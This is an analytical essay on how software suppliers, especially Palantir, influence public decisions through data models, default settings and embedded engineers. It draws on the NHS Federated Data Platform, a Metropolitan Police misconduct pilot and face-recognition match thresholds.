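# How a software vendor's worldview enters government decisions through data models, defaults and embedded engineers

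## How software can carry its supplier's values into a public decision

Public bodies use bought software to help decide who receives a benefit, which patient has an operation and whom the police investigate first. The company that writes the software makes many choices before any official opens a case, such as what a record contains, what the default settings are and what appears at the top of the screen. Those choices draw on the supplier's assumptions, priorities and interests. Its *vendor worldview* is made up of these, so far as they show in how it designs, configures, sells or runs a product. People disagree about how much of this worldview reaches the decisions, and they often mean different things by it.

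Louis Mosley, who runs the UK and European business of the American data-analysis company Palantir, told MPs in July 2025 how its software helps hospital managers choose which patient gets an operating slot (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). A hospital keeps its list of patients and theatres in one system and its staff rota in another. Palantir's software combines the two so that a manager can see which staff are free and pick a patient. The choice then goes back into the hospital's own records.

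Now suppose a cancellation frees 90 minutes on Thursday. Two patients have the same clinical priority. Patient A has waited 40 weeks for a 50-minute operation, and patient B has waited 25 weeks for one that takes 85 minutes. A screen that sorts by waiting time puts A on top. A screen that sorts by how well the operation fills the gap puts B on top. Assume that neither order breaks a rule. The manager may pick either name, but a manager with a dozen gaps to fill will often take the top one. If the supplier chose the sort order, the supplier has had a hand in who waits. (The patients are invented. Mosley described the task, not a case in which the software changed anyone's date.)

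Mosley was talking about the NHS Federated Data Platform (FDP), which connects data within and between NHS organisations in England. It runs on Foundry, Palantir's commercial data platform. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes the FDP as an overlay on an organisation's existing datasets, with a separate version for each participating hospital trust. Palantir leads the group of suppliers under a contract that will run until 2029, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026).

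An *ontology*, in this kind of software, is a model of the kinds of thing an organisation deals with, the links between them and the actions users may take on them. The NHS's *canonical data model* is its shared set of definitions for things such as patients, beds and appointments. If the model doesn't record whether a patient needs an interpreter, no list built on it can take that need into account. A *default* is the setting, threshold or next step that applies unless someone changes it, such as the sort order on the theatre screen.

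A *forward deployed engineer* is a supplier's engineer who works inside the customer's organisation and builds the system around its work. Prospect's *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (2025) points out that Microsoft does not usually send engineers to watch its clients use Excel, although former Palantir staff like to compare the two companies. *Lock-in* occurs when the expense and difficulty of leaving a supplier outweigh the gain from a better alternative. A locked-in hospital may keep a system it has come to dislike.

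### A test for influence

The theatre example suggests a test for any supplier's software: would another product have led to a different decision under the same law and with the same data? If the hospital had written "sort by waiting time" into its specification, every bidder would have built that list, patient A would have come out on top, and the choice would have been the hospital's. If the specification left the order open and the supplier's designers chose it, another product might well have sent a different patient to theatre.

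A programming error can also change outcomes when one supplier's software replaces another's, so any difference needs an explanation before anyone attributes it to values. If every scheduling product on the market treats an empty operating theatre as the main thing to avoid, swapping products changes nothing, although the assumption still affects who waits. A hospital is also unlikely to run two systems side by side just to compare them, so the evidence usually has to come from less precise methods, such as comparing outcomes before and after someone changed a setting, or rerunning old cases in an audit.

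### Politics, design and money

A company's "worldview" can mean its declared politics, the assumptions in its software's design or its commercial interest. People who argue publicly about Palantir tend to conflate the three, but claims about each need different evidence.

Design assumptions are the least visible way that software carries its supplier's values. Mosley told MPs that Foundry can control access by "role plus purpose", while older systems use role alone. A customer sets up a container of data for one purpose, such as scheduling, and admits only the people who need it for that purpose. This design reflects the view that privacy depends on the reason for looking at a record as well as the viewer's job. A product that checked only job titles could show the same employee more data. Such differences can arise without anyone holding a political opinion, and the designers may never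 have thought of them as a matter of values.

A supplier's commercial interests can also shape its software, regardless of ideology. Mosley said Palantir earns its money by licensing software and derives no economic benefit from NHS data. If so, it has little reason to sell patient records and good reason to want customers to renew and find more uses for the platform. A supplier that markets its product as a way to fill operating theatres would have a motive to make theatre use the headline figure and sort by it by default.

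Suppliers' declared politics attract most of the attention, and few suppliers have declared theirs at as much length as Palantir. In 2025 its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, published *The Technological Republic*, which they call a political treatise. They argue that Silicon Valley has wasted its talent on shopping and advertising and should rebuild its relationship with government. They write that its engineering elite has an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation", and that people who build far-reaching technology "have a responsibility to expose and defend their views".

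In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point version of the book on X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it took positions on matters as far from data analysis as the military draft. In point 21 the company says that some cultures have produced vital advances while others "remain dysfunctional and regressive", and in point 22 it attacks "hollow pluralism". *MPs warn Palantir influence over British state is 'unacceptable point of weakness'* (Glenton, 2026) quotes both. Critics called the statement evidence of "techno-fascism", according to DW's *Palantir* (2026).

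This is hard to reconcile with what Mosley had told MPs nine months earlier, that Palantir does not take political positions as a company. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that Palantir had increased its presence in the public sector despite a "clear mismatch with UK values". *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (Muvija M, 2026) lists the committee's grounds as the company's supply of software to the US military and immigration services, the political views of its co-founder Peter Thiel, and the manifesto.

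### Why a founder's politics is weak evidence

None of those grounds concerns what the software does with a waiting list. A founder's opinions, such as support for hard power, affect patient B's operation only if someone turns them into a design choice, the customer's own configuration leaves that choice in place, and the result differs from what a rival product would have given.

It is also unclear whose politics would count. Thiel, who chairs the company, has described British affection for the NHS as "Stockholm syndrome". Karp, by Mosley's account, has said the opposite and wishes the United States had a system like it. Both men helped to found the firm that supplies Foundry, and their views of public healthcare would lead to different predictions about how the product behaves.

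*UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract* (Clark, 2026) quotes the committee's statement that its view was "not ideologically motivated or driven by concerns about the quality of their products". The committee was worried about lock-in and wanted the government to stay free to choose its suppliers, especially in healthcare and national security. But it also wanted a replacement from British providers "more compatible with UK values", so its report rests on both values and dependence. The argument about dependence would hold even if Palantir had never published anything political.

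In at least one account, a Palantir executive's convictions shaped the product. *Prospect* draws on Max Chafkin's biography of Thiel, which credits Karp with insisting on privacy safeguards, namely controls over who could see which data and a log of every search. Thiel was sceptical at first. (Mosley gave MPs a different history, in which Thiel's own concern for civil liberties was part of the reason for founding the company.) Customers still decided how to use the software. A former engineer told Chafkin that when government clients suggested looking up ex-girlfriends, Palantir's staff would remind them that the system logged searches, and then let them look up whoever they wanted.

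Critics who worry about a supplier's politics have a stronger argument than biased design. Talking Rights' *The Case of Palantir* (2025), a human-rights blog article, observes that the software needs continual updates, and that a supplier could put a back door in one or withhold the next. A government that depends on the product must therefore trust the people who run the supplier, and their opinions become relevant to that trust. This argument about what a supplier could do later depends on lock-in, and it would apply to any supplier on which a government relied as heavily.

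Politics can also determine whether a company offers its services. In July 2025 Mosley told MPs that Palantir does not pick and choose among government policies. *Prospect* reports that in October he said the company would not bid for work on the government's digital identity scheme, because the scheme was controversial and had not been in the governing party's manifesto. Mosley presented this as deference to voters, but the company was still judging which government policies had enough of a mandate to deserve its help.

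### How discretion moves into the system

The idea that technical systems carry values is older than Palantir. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications, including the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that every category makes some things visible and leaves others out, and that people stop seeing a classification as a choice once it is built into forms and records. They also studied a project to classify nurses' work so that hospital records would show work they had tended to leave out. Its compilers had to decide what counted as a nursing intervention, and they included humour. The argument also applies to a software system's ontology, because officials cannot easily weigh what the model omits.

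In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that law, social norms, markets and what he called architecture all regulate what people do, and that in a computer system the architecture is code. He compared the networks at two American universities in the 1990s. At Chicago anyone could plug in a machine and use the network anonymously. Harvard admitted only registered machines, which made users traceable. Network technology allowed either arrangement, and at Chicago a commitment to free speech guided the choice. Unlike a statute, a rule in code needs no official to enforce it and gives the user little chance to disobey.

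Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis applied the argument to government offices in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Political scientists had long held that front-line officials make policy in practice by using their own judgement when they apply general rules to particular people. Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers changed the use of that judgement in two Dutch services, student grants and traffic fines. At first officials handled files and met applicants. Later they worked through a screen that prompted them for answers. Eventually the system processed ordinary cases by itself, and for traffic fines this covered every step from photographing the number plate to posting the fine. Much of the officials' discretion passed to the people who turned the statute into a working program, because a statute rarely defines its terms precisely enough for a computer and someone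 has to settle what they mean.

This is the most useful of the three works for questions about suppliers, but it has to be applied with care. The theatre manager in the FDP example still picks a name, so the example belongs to the stage at which a screen prompts the official, where influence is softer and harder to measure. System designers may also be civil servants, contractors or a vendor's staff, so we can't tell whose values they apply just from knowing that discretion has moved to them. That has to be settled by applying the counterfactual test to each case.

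### "The customer decides"

Suppliers answer that they provide a tool and the customer decides how to use it. Asked where the NHS's data could go, Mosley replied, "It is not Palantir's decision; it is the data controller's decision." The data controller is the body legally responsible for the data, here usually a hospital trust. Ministers say much the same. Baroness Merron told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Palantir "operates strictly under the instruction of NHS England" (Hansard, *NHS*, 2026).

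Mosley told the committee that the NHS now fully owns many aspects of managing its data and ontology, with no Palantir involvement, and that a trust with a good application of its own need not give it up. Where that is true, the answer to the test will often be "no". But these points mostly concern who may see data and who is legally responsible for it, not who chose the sort order. Mosley also said that when a client starts out, Palantir often configures the software and trains the first users. Many defaults are set at that stage.

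The customer's freedom also depends on what the supplier is willing to change. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists about AI in British public services. One said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent" and could send feedback but had no guarantee of a timely response. Another described a market of very few specialist providers who want to apply their own proprietary AI and charge councils for it. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show how a customer can have every legal right to decide and still lack the software setting it would need.

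Those complaints were about suppliers in general, and Palantir is not the largest. Lyu and colleagues put Microsoft's UK public contracts at over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times Palantir's. That figure seems to cover only AI contracts, since it fits a ranking of AI suppliers that *Prospect* cites. If so, Microsoft receives even more government spending in total. Bill McCluggage, a former director of IT strategy at the Cabinet Office, thinks the government depends much more heavily on Microsoft than on Palantir. In an opinion article, *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, he blames licensing terms, the cost of moving data out, and habit. He says a generation of civil servants has worked only with Microsoft's products and finds it hard to imagine working any other way.

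## Data models: what officials can see, link and act on

Officials who use Foundry mostly see the ontology rather than the original records beneath it. Palantir's *The Ontology system* presents the ontology as a model of an organisation's decisions, "not simply the data".

At each step in building an ontology, someone makes choices that later users may never notice. In an invented example, a benefits fraud unit has 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom live in 20 hostels, five to a hostel. No other address has more than two claimants. The unit's rule flags any address with three or more, because a fraudster who makes up claimants may send all their payments to one address.

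### From source records to objects

The unit first chooses which records to connect, such as its own claims database and any tenancy records the council may agree to share. Managers and lawyers usually decide, but a supplier can influence the choice by having a ready-made connector for one system and charging to build one for another. The FDP contract, published on Contracts Finder, lists patient administration and staff rostering systems among the sources for the canonical data model.

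Matt Hennessy, the chief data and analytics officer for NHS Greater Manchester, told MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee that his region's own system can do the same tasks as the Federated Data Platform (FDP), but is more useful because it also includes records from GPs and adult social care (*Oral evidence: Federated Data Platform*, 2026).

Data engineers then clean the records and match those that seem to describe the same person or place. An engineer could easily decide, without asking anyone, to strip out room numbers to make the addresses tidier. Five rooms in a hostel would then become one address with five claimants. If the engineer kept the numbers, there would be five addresses with one claimant each, and the rule would never flag them.

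Engineers also have to choose between overlapping sources. For the FDP's national ontology, NHS England (2025) combines two feeds of data on hospital inpatients, using the more up-to-date feed for the latest data and the more reliable one for everything older. That seems sensible, but an official who sees a sudden change at the end of a chart may not know that the source changes there too.

Cleaning data can also improve a figure without improving the service. Hennessy told MPs that a hospital can quickly shorten its waiting list by removing people who have died or already been treated. The remaining patients won't necessarily be seen any sooner.

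The next decision is which kinds of object to include and which properties, or recorded facts, each kind has. The customer's analysts and the supplier's engineers often make this decision together. The fraud unit creates object types for claimants, addresses and payments. It gives each address a postcode but no field for the type of building. Investigators therefore have no simple way to leave out hostels, even though nobody decided that hostels were suspicious.

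### How a link changes who comes under suspicion

Engineers next decide how the objects connect, and this choice can change whom the rule flags even when the law, the records and the threshold stay the same. If they link claimants by address, the rule finds 20 addresses and flags 100 people, all of them hostel residents. If they link claimants by tenancy instead, and each resident has a separate agreement, no tenancy has three claimants and the rule flags nobody.

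Suppose also that 1% of claimants are committing fraud, and that hostel residents are no more likely to do so than anyone else. The unit would catch one fraudster, on average, by investigating all 100 hostel residents. It would catch just as many by picking 100 of the 1,000 claimants at random, without putting every hostel resident under investigation. Linking by tenancy instead would miss a landlord who invented five tenants and forged five agreements. The best answer may be to link by address and exempt hostels, but that works only if the database includes the type of building.

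Foundry makes links very convenient to use. Tom Bartlett, who led the team of about 150 engineers that built the national FDP products at NHS England, told Computer Weekly that linked objects stay connected without anyone having to run a query (*Palantir: Can anyone else do what it does?*, 2026). In the fraud unit, an investigator who opened one hostel resident's file could see the other four straight away. Customers can choose to leave data unlinked, as NHS England does with the datasets in its national ontology until a particular product needs the connection.

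The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the effect of linking records at the Los Angeles Police Department, which used Palantir's software to search across many separate systems. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), she spent two and a half years on fieldwork and interviewed or observed 75 people. She describes network diagrams with lines from a person of interest to relatives, housemates, people arrested at the same time, cars and phone numbers. She calls the linked people a "secondary surveillance network", and they did not need to have had any contact with the police themselves.

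The department also scored people it thought likely to commit violent crime. It gave five points each for gang membership, a violent record, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every police contact added one point. Officers watched people with high scores more closely, which led to more stops and so to higher scores. A stop that happened because of the score added the same point as a stop that uncovered something.

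The police had adopted that scheme as their own policy, so another supplier's software could have produced the same loop. The network diagrams depended more on the product, but police analysts had drawn similar charts with other software for years. Brayne's fieldwork is good evidence that links bring more people to police attention, but it cannot show how many of them would have escaped notice if Los Angeles had bought a different product.

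### Actions, access and AI agents

An ontology also determines what users can do once they have found something. Computer Weekly's *Inside FDP* describes actions in the NHS system such as accepting a referral, cancelling a theatre session or discharging a patient. Managers usually specify the actions and engineers build them. The fraud unit might have one button to suspend a payment and another to open an investigation. If there is no button for alerting a housing officer, an investigator who finds an overcrowded flat but no fraud has to leave the system to do anything about it.

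Old systems also limit which actions the software can offer. Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that many NHS systems were never designed to accept data back from other software. Staff then have to type the decision in again, which loses much of the efficiency gain. The actions on the screen may therefore depend more on what a 20-year-old database can accept than on what anyone thought officials should be able to do.

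Programmers who turn a statute into code can also misstate the law. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, describes a computer system that Colorado introduced in 2004 to decide who qualified for benefits such as food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In less than three years, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that had no basis in federal or state law. The system also made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars, although the law did not require an answer.

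Citron argued that the programmers had in effect made new policy without the public notice and consultation that a rule change would normally need. Nothing in her account suggests that they meant to, so the case is an example of error rather than of anyone's values, though the harm to a patient who lost Medicaid would be the same.

Access rules determine who can see and use all this. Palantir describes controls that can restrict a user to particular rows or columns of a table, or let a user simulate a change but not make it. The customer normally decides who gets which permissions. In the fraud unit, investigators and managers are users but claimants are not, so claimants never see that the system has linked them, even though they could most easily point out that an address is a hostel.

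An organisation may then let AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, work with the ontology. According to Palantir, an agent takes its permissions either from a human user or from the project it belongs to. The choice matters because a project may have wider access than the person asking the question. The agent also relies on the same objects and links as everyone else. If the fraud unit asked one to explain which claimants looked risky, it could write a fluent paragraph about each of the 100 hostel residents without mentioning that they lived in hostels.

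### The Metropolitan Police conduct pilot

In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, began using Foundry to look for misconduct among its own people. A BBC documentary had just exposed serious problems in its culture. The force planned a pilot of 8 to 12 weeks, but it ran until the end of April 2026. Most of what is known about the pilot's design comes from the force's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of using personal data and how the force will reduce them. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* examines the assessment in detail.

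The pilot covered more than 50,000 current and former staff. It combined complaints, sickness records, duty rosters, custody data and stop-and-search records, and linked officers to behaviour, complaints and the units they worked in. It produced about 90 metrics from 90 data sources.

In April the Metropolitan Police announced what it had found in a single week. It had arrested two officers and suspended two others. It was assessing 98 for misconduct over abuse of the shift-rostering system and had sent prevention notices to about 500 more. It was also assessing 42 senior leaders for spending too little time in the office and investigating 12 officers for not declaring that they were Freemasons.

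Most of these were newly opened cases, not findings of guilt. The force credited its "capabilities and technologies" in general and did not identify which cases depended on links between records in Foundry. A manager might have spotted some of the roster abuse from the rosters alone. One case led to a dismissal in October 2026, when the force sacked the head of its volunteer Special Constabulary, who had used a work phone to copy intimate images of a woman. But according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*, investigators had used "lawful business monitoring" as well as Foundry, so it is hard to tell how much the ontology contributed.

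The force's example of a useful pattern was an officer who rarely came to work and had declared a second job. It also mentioned persistent absence and unusual overtime. These can be signs of wrongdoing, but also of illness or an understaffed unit. The Police Federation, which represents officers, made this objection in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*, where it called the approach "automated suspicion". Whether a manager can tell the difference depends partly on the data model. Overworked and dishonest officers may look alike if it records only each officer's overtime, but adding each unit's staffing levels would let the manager check whether everyone there is working long hours.

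The assessment shows that the force started using the data before it had finished the safeguards. Automated access controls were only partly in place, and the force had planned but not yet introduced a log of who looked at what data. It had not documented how data moved through the system and changed along the way, so it would have struggled to trace a wrong metric to its source. In mid-March, three months after live data began to flow into Foundry, users still had no basic version to test.

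The force's answer on whether to consult the staff concerned was "Considered and not required." Its data protection officer later recommended telling them what the project was for. The Metropolitan Police Federation complained that nobody had told it about the use of Palantir's AI, according to Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (2026). Brayne's book *Predict and Surveil* (2020) describes similar resistance in Los Angeles, where the police union opposed location trackers in patrol cars.

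In the assessment, the force acknowledged that it was sharing more data than it strictly needed, both because it had a broad range of uses in mind and because of "the nature of the Palantir Foundry solution". Foundry is more useful when it has more data to link, and this seems to have affected how much the force disclosed about its staff. The force would have had less reason to include sickness records in a tool that analysed only rosters. Still, it had asked for a broad view of its culture, and it might have pooled the same data with any supplier that offered one.

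This evidence concerns the product's design, not Palantir's politics. A member of the London Assembly's Police and Crime Committee worried, when it questioned Mosley in December 2026, that the company's 22-point manifesto might shape its tools. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes his answer that it had no "material bearing on the way that we've designed the software". Mosley also called the manifesto one individual's political views, which is odd because the company itself had posted it. Nothing in the assessment contradicts what he said about the software. He told the same committee that the force was again running a pilot with Palantir on integrity problems.

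### Who wrote the NHS's canonical data model

Police managers could decide for themselves how to describe their officers, but in the NHS more than 200 separate organisations have to agree on what a patient, a bed or an admission is. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the Health and Social Care Committee that this work starts with "very tedious things", such as date formats, and extends to many medical terms.

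The case for agreeing on shared definitions is strong. Hospitals adapt their record systems to local habits and rarely write down what they changed, as Computer Weekly explained in another article about the platform. Suppose one hospital counts patients as ready for discharge when a doctor signs the form, and another waits until they have transport home. A national definition would make their figures comparable. But if it used only the doctor's signature, national officials could no longer see which patients were stuck waiting for transport.

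Mosley and NHS England have described the relationship between the NHS's model and Palantir's ontology differently. Mosley treated them as the same thing when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in July 2025 that the aim was a uniform ontology, "or what the NHS calls a canonical data model". NHS England distinguishes between them. Its page *NHS Canonical Data Model (CDM)*, last edited in August 2026, describes a national logical model that is independent of any platform. A logical model defines concepts and the relationships between them, for instance that every admission belongs to one patient, and leaves each system to store them in its own way. The FDP has its own version, which covers part of the national model and which NHS England calls the ontology.

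NHS England's *Federated Data Platform*, an introduction to the published files on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the national logical model as the NHS's own work and says it "dictates the data structure" of the platform's products. Engineers can depart from the model to meet performance or application needs, but they must log the change and reconcile it with the model afterwards.

By January 2025 NHS England had put the FDP version of the canonical model on GitHub, but not the logical model behind it. In July 2025 a health minister told Parliament, in an answer recorded in Hansard, that everyone connecting to the platform had to use the canonical model. The NHS's standards directory still listed NHS England's *Canonical Data Model (CDM)* as a draft in April 2026, though by August NHS England described the model as approved. For at least part of that time, developers had a working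 model in Foundry but only an unfinished national model to check it against.

Layla Moran, who chairs the Health and Social Care Committee, asked Shadbolt who had developed the model. Shadbolt replied that much of the knowledge in it would have come from NHS staff and experts, while Palantir's engineers would have tried to fit it into their own format. He called it "quite a mixed environment". His wording suggests that he was making an informed inference rather than speaking from first-hand knowledge, but the published files are consistent with his account.

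*Critical Intellectual Property of the NHS Canonical Data Model*, by the campaign group medConfidential, reports that those files contain a Palantir server address and more than 1,000 mentions of the company. A program requesting the details of a hospital admission has to use a path that runs through the Palantir ontology. In *The Canonical Data Model and the FDP*, the developer olizilla (2025) concluded that Palantir's tools had generated the published description automatically. He accepted that another company could technically build the same interface, but questioned what it meant to own "a custom interface to proprietary platform".

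The thousand mentions are weaker evidence than they look. Software that generates a description of itself will put its own name all over it, much as a form carries the printer's name at the bottom. They don't show that Palantir decided what counts as an admission or which facts the NHS records about one. They do show that outside developers first met the NHS's definitions in the form that Foundry gives them, as objects with Foundry's kinds of properties and links. (Ministers and officials maintain that the NHS owns the model, which is a separate matter from who gave it this form.)

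NHS England says that no single implementation defines the national model, but that experience with the FDP can reveal gaps in the model and lead to changes. That is reasonable, since an untested model is unlikely to be good. But if most of the testing happens in Foundry, most of the suggested changes will come from people trying to make something work in Foundry. Outsiders could judge whether this matters if NHS England published the log of departures from the logical model, with reasons for each change.

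### How far customers write their own models

Palantir's defenders reply that the customer defines the model, and there is good evidence for this in the NHS. Bartlett's 150 engineers, who built the national products, worked for NHS England, not for Palantir. Computer Weekly pointed out that the platform also lets hospital teams build their own applications for work they know better than any national programme does. In the fraud example, a unit with capable analysts could add a hostel field in an afternoon, and the supplier would have no reason to object.

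They are less convincing when they also suggest that Foundry's ontology is unlike anything else. Bartlett told Computer Weekly that "Nothing like this exists in any other software platform", but Shadbolt told MPs that the ontology was "not a unique piece of IP" and that the medical profession had agreed standards of its own. Shadbolt meant the terms and the relationships between them, which anyone can write down, while Bartlett meant the software that keeps the data together with its definitions, permitted actions and security rules. Computer Weekly compared the product with its rivals part by part and found that other suppliers offer each component, but no single European company sells them all ready-assembled.

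If Shadbolt is right about the content, an NHS definition of a bed need not reflect much of Palantir's worldview, because any competent supplier would have been given much the same definition. The supplier's assumptions are more likely to be in the software's design: that users should see linked records together, that a finding should lead to an action, and that more data makes the system better. A customer can write every definition itself and still accept these assumptions. The police assessment is the clearest sign of this, because the force chose its own subject and then shared extra data partly to suit the product.

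Customers also differ greatly in how much they can write themselves. Hennessy told the Health and Social Care Committee that the places gaining most from the FDP had started with spreadsheets and paper. Those places have the least to compare the FDP with. He also said that the NHS had lost digital staff in recent reorganisations, and that it relied too much on suppliers' skills because it had failed to develop its own workforce.

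## Defaults: preset thresholds, sharing settings and workflows

A public body with too few technical staff to write its own data model will probably also struggle to review the software's settings. These settings determine how alike two faces must be before the software shows a match, which outside agencies may search a police force's records, and where a doctor's order goes when its address is incomplete. The vendor's defaults apply unless the public body changes them.

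### Why people leave defaults alone

Changing a default takes effort, because someone has to find the setting, work out what it does, test an alternative and perhaps retrain the staff who rely on it. People also tend to treat a default as advice. A police administrator who sees a match threshold of 80% may assume that the supplier's engineers tested several figures and chose the best one for police work, when the engineers may have picked a round number that suited most of their customers.

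In public bodies, it may also be unclear who has the authority to change the setting. The IT department holds the password, detectives use the results, and lawyers have to defend them. Whoever raises the threshold will get the blame if the system then misses a suspect, but nobody in particular gets the blame for leaving it unchanged.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a choice between two options, that is roughly the difference between 37 in 100 people picking an option when they have to ask for it and 63 in 100 keeping it when it is preselected. A summary from Columbia Business School, where three of the four authors worked, gives a slightly more cautious range of 0.63 to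 0.68.

The results behind this average vary widely. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that chance explains almost none of this variation (the usual measure, I², was 98%) and that many of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. They argue that a default's effect depends partly on how much time people have to decide.

Much of the best-known research is also about personal choices, such as organ donation, pensions and car insurance. A police force with lawyers and technical advisers may behave differently, so 0.68 is not an estimate of how often agencies keep a supplier's settings. The research is still a good reason not to assume that customers agreed with a setting just because they could have changed it.

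### Face-match thresholds

Face-search software scores each pair of photographs for similarity, and the threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match. Suppose a police force runs 1,500 searches, and in 500 of them the person in the photograph is in the database. Any match in the other 1,000 is wrong. At a low threshold, the software finds 475 of the 500 people and produces 50 wrong matches. A high threshold reduces the wrong matches to one, but the software then finds only 400 people.

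The low setting therefore finds 75 more people but also produces 49 more wrong matches. If the force thinks a wrong match is as bad as a missed one, it should choose the low setting. If it thinks a wrong match is twice as bad, the 49 extra wrong matches are as bad as 98 missed ones, and the high setting is better. The two settings are equally good when a wrong match is about 1.5 times as bad as a missed one (75 divided by 49).

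The correct weight depends on how bad it is to investigate an innocent person compared with failing to identify a guilty one, so an engineer can't find it by testing the software. A police force might reasonably judge this differently for shoplifting and murder.

The best setting also depends on how many of the force's searches are for people outside the database. If it ran 2,000 such searches instead of 1,000, the low setting would produce 98 more wrong matches than the high one. The low setting would then be better only if the force considered a wrong match less than about 0.8 times as bad as a missed one. A supplier that shared the force's values exactly could still choose the wrong default, because it wouldn't know how many searches of each kind the force would run.

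The best-known dispute over such a default dates from July 2018. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, at its default threshold of 80%. The test compared all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public mugshots and cost $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or just over 5%. Connecticut Public (2018) reported that people of colour made up 39% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress.

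Amazon had chosen the 80% default, and it replied that the ACLU should have changed it. The company called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs" and the like, The Washington Times (2018) reported. It recommended 99% for police work and got very different results in its own test, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. But on the day the ACLU's test came out, Amazon had said it guided police customers to use 95%, according to a timeline from the ACLU of Northern California.

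Amazon was right that the test did not measure the best its software could do. The ACLU had measured the results a customer would get without changing the settings, and it also complained that Amazon made no effort to ask users what they wanted Rekognition for. A police department that had missed the guidance would have searched for suspects at a setting that Amazon itself considered suitable for recognizing hot dogs. The test is too old to be much use in judging the accuracy of current software, but Rekognition's default is a clear example of a supplier choosing one setting for very different uses.

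### The British threshold that went up and came down again

In the United Kingdom, the police made the choice themselves. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Forces search it about 25,000 times a month with an algorithm the Home Office bought from Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports a test of that algorithm. The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, among about 180,000 custody images. The table gives the share of people in the database whom the software found, and the share of searches for people outside it that produced a wrong match.

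| Threshold | Found, if in the database | Wrong match, everyone | Wrong match, Black women | Wrong match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Across the invented force's 1,500 searches, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would find eight more people and produce 25 more wrong matches. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong match were less than about a third as bad as a missed one. But these figures are based on fairly clear photographs, and the laboratory warns that forces may need to adjust the threshold for images of different quality.

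A wrong match can make a suspect of someone whose custody photograph resembles the person in the search image. Most of the wrong candidates in the test belonged to the same demographic group as that person. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was therefore far more likely to bring another Black woman under suspicion than a similar search for a white woman was to bring another white woman under suspicion. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every wrong match, but the software then found 87% of the Black volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 98% of the Asian ones.

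Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the facial recognition technology was biased. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision a month later.

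At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number that returned a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. It's hard to say how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about eight in every 100 correct matches. If the police stayed within that range, either most of the missing leads pointed to the wrong people, or real police images are so much worse than the volunteers' photographs that many correct matches disappeared too. Following up a sample of the leads that only the lower setting produced could show which explanation is right.

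The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. But according to the Home Office's summary, the software at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. Compared with the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

The customers made this value judgement, not the supplier. Forces noticed the missing leads straight away, while wrong matches harmed people outside the police who might never learn why an officer had called. The Home Office was also slow to update its software. Cognitec had released the tested version in 2020 and improved it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

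Wilding and Boffey quote a reply from the Home Office but none from Cognitec. The department told them that trained officers carefully reviewed every result, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that human review was less reliable than this reply implied. It reported that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on matches. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

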